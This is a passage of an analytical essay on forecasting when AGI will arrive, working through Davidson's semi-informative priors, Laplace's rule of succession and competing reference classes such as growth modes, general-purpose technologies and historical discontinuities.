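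This class has no completed cases, so the yearly limit isn't a base rate in the usual sense. Both the number of technologies and the number expected to arrive are guesses. If twenty technologies qualified instead of ten, the limit would halve. The limit also applies only to the average. One technology could have a yearly chance close to 1/20 if the other nine had almost no chance, and the chances would still add up to only 0.5 over a decade. Davidson thought the check was highly relevant in principle, because a method that gives absurd results for other technologies shouldn't be trusted on AI, but he gave the numbers very little weight.

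### Developments that transformed work and society

Some people doubt that AGI will arrive soon because its effects would be so large. Davidson tried to quantify this objection by asking how often technology has transformed work and society. He suggested two cases: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution.

Two such events in 10,000 years would make the yearly chance about 1 in 5,000. But people invent far more in a modern year than they did in an ancient one, so Davidson assumed that the chance of a transformation in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Elsewhere in the report he used growth in French GDP per person as a rough measure of progress. By that measure, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 saw only as much progress as 139 years at the average pace since 1956. Weighting the years by progress raises the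 yearly chance today to about 1 in 130. He treated this as an upper limit for AGI, because AGI in particular is less likely than a transformation of any kind.

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Even if transformations arrived at random at a steady rate, two cases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the estimate to three and a half times it (the 95% confidence interval). For a limit of 1/130, the range is roughly 1/1,100 to 1/36. Anyone who thinks AGI would matter more than farming or industry did has no past cases to use. Davidson still found the class somewhat informative, because he thinks technologies with larger effects tend to be harder to develop.

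### Mathematical conjectures

Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, though Davidson considered them the least relevant. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked at how long notable conjectures took to resolve. It didn't choose them explicitly for difficulty. An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. At that rate, half of the conjectures would still be open after about 118 years.

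This statistic is more useful than an average time to solution because it gives a chance per year of trying, which a forecaster can apply to a problem that is still open, such as AGI. Selection may still affect it, though in the opposite direction from Davidson's list of technologies. Conjectures that stay open for decades become famous, while mathematicians tend to forget those proved within a month, so a list of notable conjectures probably contains too many hard ones. The typical conjecture may be quicker to resolve.

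Davidson included conjectures because AGI might depend on a single deep insight, such as a new algorithm. But he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove and usually need no equipment, while AI researchers need large amounts of computing power and still disagree about what would count as success.

AI has begun to change how quickly conjectures are resolved. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, writes that language models have started refuting long-standing conjectures and have solved long-open problems for a few thousand dollars. Nature reports that one of OpenAI's GPT models solved a problem about sets of whole numbers that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1966. So 1 in 170 is probably too low for forecasting how many conjectures will be resolved next year. Davidson's use of the figure is less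 affected, because he was asking what someone should have expected in 1956, when people had to do all the work.

### Sudden jumps in progress

Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts also studied how suddenly technologies have improved (*Historical Continuity of Progress*, 2019). The organization wanted to know whether AI might make a large leap on the way to human-level ability, which could give one group a decisive advantage over everyone else.

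The researchers took a measure of performance, such as the time a message needs to cross the Atlantic, and extended its past trend. When performance jumped above the trend, they calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. For example, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that a jump in computer chess in 2007 was equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. The researchers had to use judgment to decide how to extend each trend.

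*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly produced more progress than another century would have brought at the earlier rate, and five more clearly produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. AI Impacts' main page on the study counts 53 events that either produced less than a century's progress or were less clear. Grace (2015) put the first nuclear weapons at roughly 6,000 years of progress in one step. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of the findings, puts the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, at 2,085 years of progress in the speed of short messages, and the second, eight years later, at another 1,335.

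We can't use these figures to estimate how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts went looking for abrupt cases. According to Discover Magazine, it offered between $50 and $500 to anyone who sent in a strong example. The ten large jumps it found across 37 trends are therefore probably many more than a random sample of technologies would contain.

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, also depends on how slow that progress was. A jump from 100 to 150 equals 50 years of progress if the quantity had been rising by 1 a year, but only five years if it had been rising by 10. AI is already improving quickly by most measures, so even a large jump would look small on this scale. If time horizons double every four months, a sudden tenfold increase would equal only about 13 months of progress.

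The study is mainly useful for timelines as a warning about trend extrapolation. In 1857, someone extending the trend in the speed of Atlantic messages would have expected to wait some two thousand years for the speed the cable provided in 1858. A few cases like this are enough to show that extrapolation can fail badly, though we don't know how often it does. The study doesn't measure how long breakthroughs take, so it gives no first-trial probability for AGI.

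### Flight, nuclear energy and fusion

People who argue about AI timelines often cite a single breakthrough instead of data, and powered flight is a common choice. In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in December 1903. The story relies on Wilbur's memory of a remark he made seven years earlier, after a disappointing season of glider tests.

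The usual example from nuclear energy is Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking nonsense. Physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor nine years later. Rutherford was speaking about bombarding atoms with particles, which used far more energy than it released. Nobody discovered fission, the reaction that reactors use, until the end of 1938. He may well have been right about every method he knew of, but he wrongly assumed there were no others.

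Both stories show that a technology can succeed within a few years of a leading expert doubting it. They don't show that expert doubt is uninformative, or that it is a sign of imminent success. Suppose that ten of 100 ambitious technologies arrive within a decade, and that experts doubted six of those ten and 81 of the other 90. Only 7% of the technologies that experts doubted (6 of 87) would have arrived within the decade, compared with 31% of the ones they didn't doubt (4 of 13). The experts' doubts would have been informative, even though people would mostly remember the six successes that, like the Wright brothers', experts had doubted.

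It is also hard to tell from a single case why things happened as they did. One explanation for the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons is that a lump of uranium or plutonium above a certain size releases its energy explosively. In a LessWrong discussion, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one commenter objects that this physics is not the whole explanation, because producing enough of these materials was a large part of the technological progress. Another participant warns against forcing patterns onto the history of technology. If the physics explains the suddenness, the analogy with AI holds only if machine intelligence has a similar threshold. If the main reason was the building of factories, the closest parallel is the construction of data centres, which anyone can watch.

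Controlled fusion is the usual example of a technology that took longer than predicted. Physicists began serious work on it around 1950, and in 1955 Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted success within two decades. There is still no commercial fusion power station. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid.

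Fusion shows that a well-funded field can work for more than seventy years toward a goal that experts consider feasible without reaching it. That weakens Davidson's argument that a long effort is a sign of promise, at least if promise means success within a lifetime. But one example doesn't show how common such cases are. Adding fusion to his list, as 75 years of effort without success, would raise the average effort per success only from 78 years to 85.

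## Turning a base rate into a probability of AGI by a given year

A first-trial probability doesn't account for what happened after research began. By the end of 2020, people had been trying to build AGI for 64 years without success, and a forecaster has to take that into account when estimating the probability for a future year. Davidson started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record so far.

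### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The raw record gives 100% after only three sunrises, which is too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance $p$ of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

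$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

You get the same answer by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the share of successes.

To apply the rule to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial. There have been no successes, and each failure makes low values of $p$ more likely. After $n$ failures, the weight on each value is proportional to $(1-p)^n$, so the average value of $p$ is

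$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After the 64 failed years to the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\cdots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

This leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson chose that year because Karnofsky said in 2016 that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

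He thought 20% was too high, because the same rule gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. This mistake also affects its estimates for later years. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it didn't arrive in earlier years. But people already had good reason for doubt in 1956, because ambitious research rarely succeeds at once. By similar reasoning, a building that has stood for a month would have an even chance of coming down within another month, although most buildings last much longer.

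The estimates for the early years also depend on the unit of time. If each month counts as a trial, rather than each year, the chance of AGI in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. The figure for 2036 stays at about 20%, because by then hundreds of real failures outweigh the two imaginary observations.

### The four inputs

Davidson kept the assumption of a constant but unknown chance of success, and let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes. He called the result a semi-informative prior because the choices draw on common sense and similar research efforts.

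| Input | What it determines | Laplace's rule for AGI | Davidson's starting choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes | How slowly failures lower the estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | One year | One year |

If the first-trial probability is $1/N$ and there are $v$ virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after $n$ failures is

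$$\frac{1}{N + n/v}$$

Virtual successes are the imaginary successes in Laplace's rule, and a forecaster uses more of them the surer she is of the first-trial probability. Suppose she starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 years of failure. With one virtual success she lowers the chance to 1/200, with ten only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one to 1/1100. If the true chance were 1/100, a century of failure would happen about 37% of the time, so it should lower her estimate somewhat but not drastically. Davidson preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. A higher number would suit someone who knew quite precisely how hard the task was from many closely similar past cases.

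### From the inputs to 2036

With one virtual success, the chance that the next $m$ years all fail is

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n}\times\frac{N+n}{N+n+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{N+n+m-2}{N+n+m-1} = \frac{N+n-1}{N+n+m-1}$$

The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

For $N = 300$, with 64 failures and 16 years to go, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. Changing the first-trial probability from Laplace's 1/2 to 1/300 cuts the forecast from 20% to 4.2%.

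If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years to go. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%. The denominator stays the same because each year adds a failure and removes a future trial. So every year without AGI lowers the forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point, until it reaches zero at the end of 2036. The forecast falls by the same amount whether AI made no progress that year or became able to do half of all office work.

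Almost all of the fall comes from having fewer years left. Between 2020 and 2026, the chance of AGI in the next year drops only from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance within the next sixteen years stays at 4.2%.

The first-trial probability matters much more, as the table shows.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
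| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson's formula gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have been failing to build it since the 1950s. Even with Laplace's very optimistic starting point, 64 failures left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. To put that chance at only 1% in 2020, a forecaster would have needed a first-trial probability of about 1/1500, which means expecting, before research began, that AGI would probably take some 1,500 years. Otherwise she would need evidence about AI itself, which the formula doesn't use.

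Changing the start date makes less difference. Davidson considered starting in 2000, roughly when somebody with a billion dollars could first have bought as much computing power as a human brain has. That raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. If every year since then counts as a full trial, the probability falls to 0.2%. Weighting the years before 1956 by technological progress reduces them to 139 trials and gives 3.1%.

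### Counting research instead of years

This calculation gives a year in the 1950s, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as a year with more than 20,000 researchers. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years devoted to AI so far. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need, and because progress in a mature field tends to take more work.

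He still needed a first-trial probability for these new trials. He kept 1/300 per year for a field that grows at a typical rate and adjusted for AI's faster growth. He took 4.3% a year as typical, based on the growth of American research between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, based on the number of peer-reviewed papers.

A year of 11% growth contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth. So AI's first 64 years were equivalent to about 160 years in a typical field, and the next 16 would be equivalent to about 40. The formula gives

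$$\frac{40}{300+160+40-1} \approx 8\%$$

Faster growth increases both the number of past failures and the number of future opportunities for success. But when $N$ is 300, the extra failures lower the yearly chance only moderately, and the forecast nearly doubles.

The growth rates are uncertain. The rates Davidson found for AI in different sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, which would put the probability of AGI by 2036 between 3% and 11%. If he had taken 8.6% as typical, which was the upper end of the rates for individual fields, his central estimate would have been 5%.

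### Counting computing power

In Davidson's third version, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop any AI system. This required him to convert research effort into computing power. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for an image-recognition task by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort in AI had roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power.

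At this exchange rate, a tenfold increase in computing power counts for about as much as 11 years of research in a typical field. Davidson started with the computing power that one dollar would buy in 1956. Training GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million, took nearly 18 orders of magnitude more, equivalent to almost 200 years of research without success.

For the period to 2036, he assumed that the price of computation would fall 100-fold. If the largest training run then cost $100 million, computing power would rise by 3.3 orders of magnitude, giving a 7% chance of AGI. If it cost $100 billion, the rise would be 6.3 orders of magnitude and the chance 13%. The average of the two probabilities is about 10%.

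Davidson's central figure for computing power was higher, at 15%, because he also used biological comparisons. In one of them, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run matches all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. Failures count only after training runs exceed the computation a human brain does in two weeks. By 2020 the largest run was only a few hundred times that amount, so there had been few failures to lower the estimate.

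He acknowledged that these comparisons departed somewhat from the spirit of the report. The method was supposed to avoid assumptions about how anyone would build AGI, but the comparisons resemble the ones in Cotra's model, so the 15% is partly an inside view.

### Computing power since 2021

In his final central estimate, Davidson assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. Combined with falling prices, this implied that computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year. Actual growth seems to have been much faster. In John Crox's comparison, the measured growth rates were 10.7-fold a year for effective computation and about threefold for algorithms, which implies that computing power itself grew about 3.6-fold a year.

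At that rate, computing power rises by 3.3 orders of magnitude in six years. Davidson's cautious case assumes this much growth by 2036, but it would be complete by the end of 2026. The growth his central case assumes by 2036 would be complete in 2028.

We can put this into the same formula, using his exchange rate and leaving out the biological comparisons. By the end of 2026, the failures would be equivalent to about 230 years in a typical field. Ten more years of 3.6-fold growth a year would add 60, giving a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. If growth slowed to 1.9-fold a year, the chance would be about 5%. Both are well above the 2.6% from counting calendar years. But the faster rate would mean more than a 300,000-fold increase by 2036, and it isn't clear that anyone could pay for that.

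### Combining the versions

Davidson didn't know which kind of trial was best, so he used all three. For his central estimate, he gave 30% weight each to years, research effort and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted these weights according to how well each version fitted the fact that AGI had not arrived by 2020.

For example, with his central inputs, counting years gives an 82% chance that AGI would not have arrived by 2020, while counting research effort gives 65%. Because AGI had not arrived by then, a forecaster who began with equal weights on the two should now put about 56% on counting years and 44% on counting research effort. The weight on AGI being impossible also rises, because that hypothesis gave a 100% chance of no AGI by 2020.

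| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Weighted combination | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The figures are the chances of AGI by 2036, as judged at the end of 2020. The weighted combination gives a central estimate of 20% for AGI by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%.

The range from 1% to 18% comes from Davidson varying his assumptions, and isn't a statistical confidence interval. For the low figure, he started from 1/1000, gave no weight to computing power, and gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. For the high figure, he started from 1/100, assumed fast growth, and mostly ignored failures before 2000. He considered both estimates quite extreme, because each combines several choices that all lower or all raise the probability. He set the weights by intuition.

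The 8% is also out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate would fall to 4.6%, with his assumptions about growth unchanged. The 4.6% is the figure to compare with current forecasts for 2036, although faster growth in computing power would raise it.

### Is AI research a series of trials?

A constant yearly chance of success is clearly unrealistic, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and each year's research depends on what came before. Davidson agreed, and tested how much this assumption mattered by supposing that AGI needs several independent components, each with its own semi-informative prior. He kept the chance of success in the first century at 25% regardless of the number of components. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one component to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. Needing many components makes success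 less likely in the early decades, so more of the 25% has to fall in later ones.

He also tried a version in which researchers have to complete the steps in order. After about fifty years of research, its yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of those in the original version.

These results depend on not knowing how many components are still missing. Suppose you know that three independent ones are, and Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The chance of getting all three is

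$$0.2^3 = 0.8\%$$

If only one easy component were missing, the chance could be far above 20%. Davidson's answer shows that assuming constant trials causes little error by itself. It also shows how much a forecast could improve with knowledge of what remains to be done, which is the kind of evidence he excluded.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explanation of the method made a more basic objection, that there is no clear-cut "first trial" to have a probability, and called the resulting prior useless. The name is awkward, but a forecaster can choose the number without imagining a first trial. She can ask how likely AGI was to arrive within a century of serious effort, which is a hard question but a clear one, and work backwards from her answer.

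### Subjective inputs and precise answers

Davidson expected people to get different answers from his method, and published an online tool in which readers can enter their own inputs. He also admitted that his choice of inputs might not reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. A slightly easier target should have a slightly higher first-trial probability, but reference classes like "ambitious technologies" are too vague for estimating the difference.

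The economist Robin Hanson, one of the report's academic reviewers, opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by remarking that in papers that fall short of the mathematical ideal, readers have to dig for assumptions scattered through the text. This report is easy to misread. Epoch AI, for example, gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that figure is his resulting chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have made that chance about 15%.

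Another academic reviewer was uncomfortable with expressing so much uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a 50% chance, but the second person should change their estimate much more after the first ten tosses. The number of virtual successes captures some of this difference but the final 8% doesn't, so it's better to quote that figure with the range.

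Readers have since disagreed about how damaging the academic reviews were. Objections to the forecast's precision are good reasons to rely on it less, but they don't imply that AGI will come earlier or later than predicted.

A reader commenting on Davidson's forum post, *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that AGI is probably closer than the method suggests because a growing number of people are asking when it will arrive. If that number keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so during the last doubling. Someone asking now is therefore quite likely to be asking shortly before AGI arrives. The argument also assumes that you can treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever ask, including people not yet born. It gives the same waiting time however hard AGI is to build, so it is a doubtful way to correct a forecast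 based on difficulty.

### Leaving out what AI can do

The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately excluded the abilities of current AI systems, how fast they are improving, and the opinions of AI researchers. He offered his result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust using this evidence. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his figures for the next few years too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI.

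Davidson also said that forecasters don't need a semi-informative prior when they have more direct evidence. If Apple has announced the date of the next iPhone, they don't need to work out how often new iPhones appear. If engineers can measure their progress towards a goal and its speed, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip, they should extrapolate from that. For AGI, the value of Davidson's prior depends on whether measures such as METR's time horizons track the remaining distance well enough to extrapolate from.

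## Choosing which past cases AI resembles

Replacing Davidson's four reference classes with others would change the forecast, and historical data alone wouldn't show which classes to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### From Venn to Hájek

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. In Venn's made-up example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so whether Madeira seems likely to harm or help him depends on which class the forecaster uses.

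The two statistics don't determine Smith's chance of getting better. Suppose that 1,000 Englishmen and 1,000 consumptives have lived in Madeira, and that 100 people belong to both groups. Those 100 could be the tenth of the Englishmen who got better or the tenth of the consumptives who got worse. Both statistics would be true either way, so Smith's chance could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for an insurer, who can narrow a class by age, sex and occupation as long as there are enough records. It doesn't help with Smith, who belongs to two narrow classes, because nobody has records of people in both. It helps even less with AGI, which is the only member of its narrowest class. The forecaster has to choose a wider class, and there are many, such as all ambitious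 technologies, all earlier AI systems, or everything that has ever changed the economy.

The problem is most obvious if you define probability as a frequency, since a frequency is always measured within some class. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argued that the rival definitions have the same problem. The classical definition, which goes back to Laplace, counts equally possible cases, so you first have to decide how to divide up the possibilities. If probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, you have to decide which evidence to include. If it is the tendency of a certain kind of setup to produce an outcome, you have to choose among the many kinds your setup belongs to.

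Someone who treats probability as personal belief can avoid choosing a reference class by accepting any consistent set of beliefs, but then her theory doesn't help her decide what to believe. If she adds a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, she has to say which frequencies, which is the same problem again. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, AGI by 2036 has no single probability, only a probability given a particular description of the situation. A forecaster who relies on her own judgment instead of base rates still has to choose a description.

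A bank that scores thousands of loan applicants can test which way of grouping them gives the smallest errors overall. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can minimize the reference class problem when many predictions are made at once, as in this case, but can't solve it for an individual prediction. That limit applies to forecasts of when AGI will first arrive.

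### AI as a new growth mode

The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with the largest economic changes in history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found three "growth modes", periods in which output grew at a roughly steady exponential rate.

| Growth mode | World output doubled about every | Speed-up over the previous mode |
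|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 220,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 240 times |
| Industry | 6 years | 150 times |

If another transition occurs and resembles the last two, world output would double every 9 to 15 days. Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a growth mode this fast might appear within a century. His argument doesn't depend on how AI works, or even on AI causing the transition, although he came to expect that machine intelligence, in the form of brain emulations, would cause it. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a faster mode could follow the present one.

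The best argument for this reference class is that it contains events of the right size, since the growth rate has already twice changed more than a hundredfold. Someone extrapolating from the farming economy of 1700 would have been badly wrong about 1900.

The earlier growth modes also give a rough date for the next one. Each multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over. World output has grown about a hundredfold since 1820, so if the industrial mode ends after multiplying output by 200 to 400, one or two doublings remain. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a doubling takes 23 years, so the new mode would start between about 2050 and 2075. If we count from 1900 instead, when output was already nearly three times its 1820 level, both dates move about 35 years later.

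The data are weak, though. Nobody recorded the output of hunters, so Hanson used estimates of prehistoric population instead. The six-year doubling time for industry also comes from a curve fitted on the assumption that the industrial transition is still under way, and the world economy has never grown that fast. With the actual doubling time of 23 years, the next mode would double output every five to eight weeks. Other researchers fit the same history with a single curve of continuously accelerating growth, in which there are no separate modes and the Industrial Revolution isn't a distinct event.

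### AI as a case without precedent

Yudkowsky argued with Hanson about this at length in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for. He accepted that the outside view works for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, where the forecaster has a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. He didn't think farming and industry were similar enough to AI to use this way.

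His reason was that farming and industry changed what people did with their intelligence but left the human brain much the same. An AI system that does AI research improves itself, and the improved version then does the next round of research. Averaging over past cases that lacked this feedback therefore tells you little about AI.

Hanson answered that people always have reasons why their case is the exception. According to a passage in the discussion of the outside view, the old rules weren't supposed to apply to the dotcom economy either, so we should expect to hear "excuses" about the next big transition. The feedback also has partial precedents. Early steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machinists use machine tools to make better machine tools. In the debate, Hanson discussed Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose laboratory built tools in the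 1960s partly to help it build better ones, but didn't race ahead of the rest of the world.

In all of these cases a human inventor took part in every round, while Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when one no longer has to. I think this difference could matter a great deal, but how much depends on what else limits AI research, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, and no reference class settles that. His argument is also more about how fast progress would be once AI can do AI research than about when it will be able to.

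His second complaint was about how people use reference classes in arguments. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) compared the phrase "outside view" to a traffic sign that orders everyone to stop, with a penalty for anyone who goes on. He thought this was justified only when the evidence is good enough to end the argument, such as a replicated series of experiments that directly address the question. In an example from the same discussion, one person uses the history of contact between human societies to predict that meeting aliens would be dangerous, while another points out that contact has become more peaceful as technology has improved and predicts extremely peaceful aliens. People in this position tend to search for the class that supports what they already think.

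One participant in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on a mailing list about the future, suggested treating predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class and counting how many came true, and how soon. Another replied that if the class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. The count would still show how far to discount such predictions in general. But it would group AGI with perpetual motion machines, and a forecaster would want to separate them using what she knows about physics and computers.

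### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in a third class by comparing it with electricity and the internet. They call these technologies "normal" even though both transformed the economy. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, just as the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies (technologies with many uses across many industries) did.

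Electricity is the best-documented example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric lighting and motors each reached about half of their potential users only in the 1920s. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David's explanation that it didn't pay to replace factories built for steam or water power while they still worked. Steam also took decades to have an effect. IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that it raised productivity only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. At first the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to make much difference, and firms had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit.

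Narayanan and Kapoor think similar delays apply to AI. In slides on the paper, Narayanan lists what slows each stage, including the time people need to learn a new tool, safety requirements, laws, and changes to organizations. Some of these barriers can last for decades. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about adoption. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. AI could match humans at virtually every cognitive task in 2030 without proving them wrong, so their comparison of AI to electricity isn't a reason to expect AGI late.

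Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about invention. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by being used, so slow adoption would slow invention too. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. But these claims rest on how AI works and can't be inferred from the history of factories. METR's later estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic counts against the first claim. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts improving itself.

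*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because an AI that eventually did every job could also start out slowly. Electricity couldn't plan its own installation, whereas an AI that can do any cognitive task could redesign the office it works in, train the staff and write the safety case. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI system. Greater capability doesn't make a regulator approve a system sooner or change who is liable when it fails. The main crux is probably how much of the delay comes from work that an AI could do, and how much from permission that only people can give.

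AI may belong to more than one class even among technologies. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) argue that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention that, like the microscope, makes further inventing easier. They find this encouraging for productivity but expect the gains to depend on how quickly firms adopt AI, and such adoption has historically taken a long time.

### Choosing a class takes inside knowledge

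When two people disagree about which class of past cases AI belongs to, each can keep adding examples that support their view and rejecting ones that don't. Stuart Armstrong calls this "reference class tennis" in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017). He points out that even when you predict how long an ordinary project will take, you choose comparable projects by matching features like the budget, the number of people and their incentives. This is much like running a regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each feature is related to the outcome.

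With records of a thousand projects, a forecaster can run a regression to find which features predict delays. Staff numbers might be one. There are no AGI outcomes to run a regression on, so she has to decide which features matter from what she knows about AI and about how technologies develop. A forecaster who compares AI to electricity has judged that being useful in many industries matters more than being able to do research. That judgment may well be right, but it is an inside view, so she can't defend it by saying that she is using the outside view.

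Armstrong thinks that a good causal explanation settles the argument over which past cases to use. His example is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for improving it. We can apply the law to a new policy without listing past policies that failed, because we know why it happens. A school, for example, can raise its test scores without teaching its pupils more. We can also tell when the law won't apply. It won't apply to a central bank that tries to raise GDP, because no shoe factory gains by falsifying its tiny share of the total.

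### Does the same cause apply?

This suggests that one way to choose is to prefer the class whose outcomes had causes that also apply to AI. Armstrong thinks Hanson's growth modes do badly by this standard. Historians can explain the spread of farming and the rise of industry separately, and he doubts that any explanation connects the two with future technology. He suggests that a newly discovered archive about the Industrial Revolution wouldn't change our view of the origins of farming. A commenter disagreed, citing Hanson's suggestion that each transition may have come from a change in how innovations spread, perhaps because denser populations allowed more division of labour. If that is right, the transitions have a common cause, and the question is whether AI would change the spread of innovations in a similar way.

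Electricity is a better comparison because economists know fairly well why its adoption took so long, but only some of the causes apply to AI. The main cause David identified is weaker, because an office that starts using AI doesn't have to replace a building designed around a steam engine. Retraining and legal liability still apply. By the same standard, Yudkowsky's demand for a precedent with self-improvement is reasonable, but no past case meets it.

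### Are there enough cases?

Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommended at least 20 to 30 projects for a reference class. Hanson's three growth modes give only two speed-ups, of about 240 and 150 times. Two numbers are very little evidence of how much such speed-ups vary, even when they are this close together. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next one runs from roughly no speed-up to tens of thousands of times.

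General-purpose technologies offer more cases. Steam, electricity, computers and the internet are well documented, and economic historians who use a broad definition list about two dozen, starting with the domestication of plants. Each case added to the list has worse data and looks less like AI.

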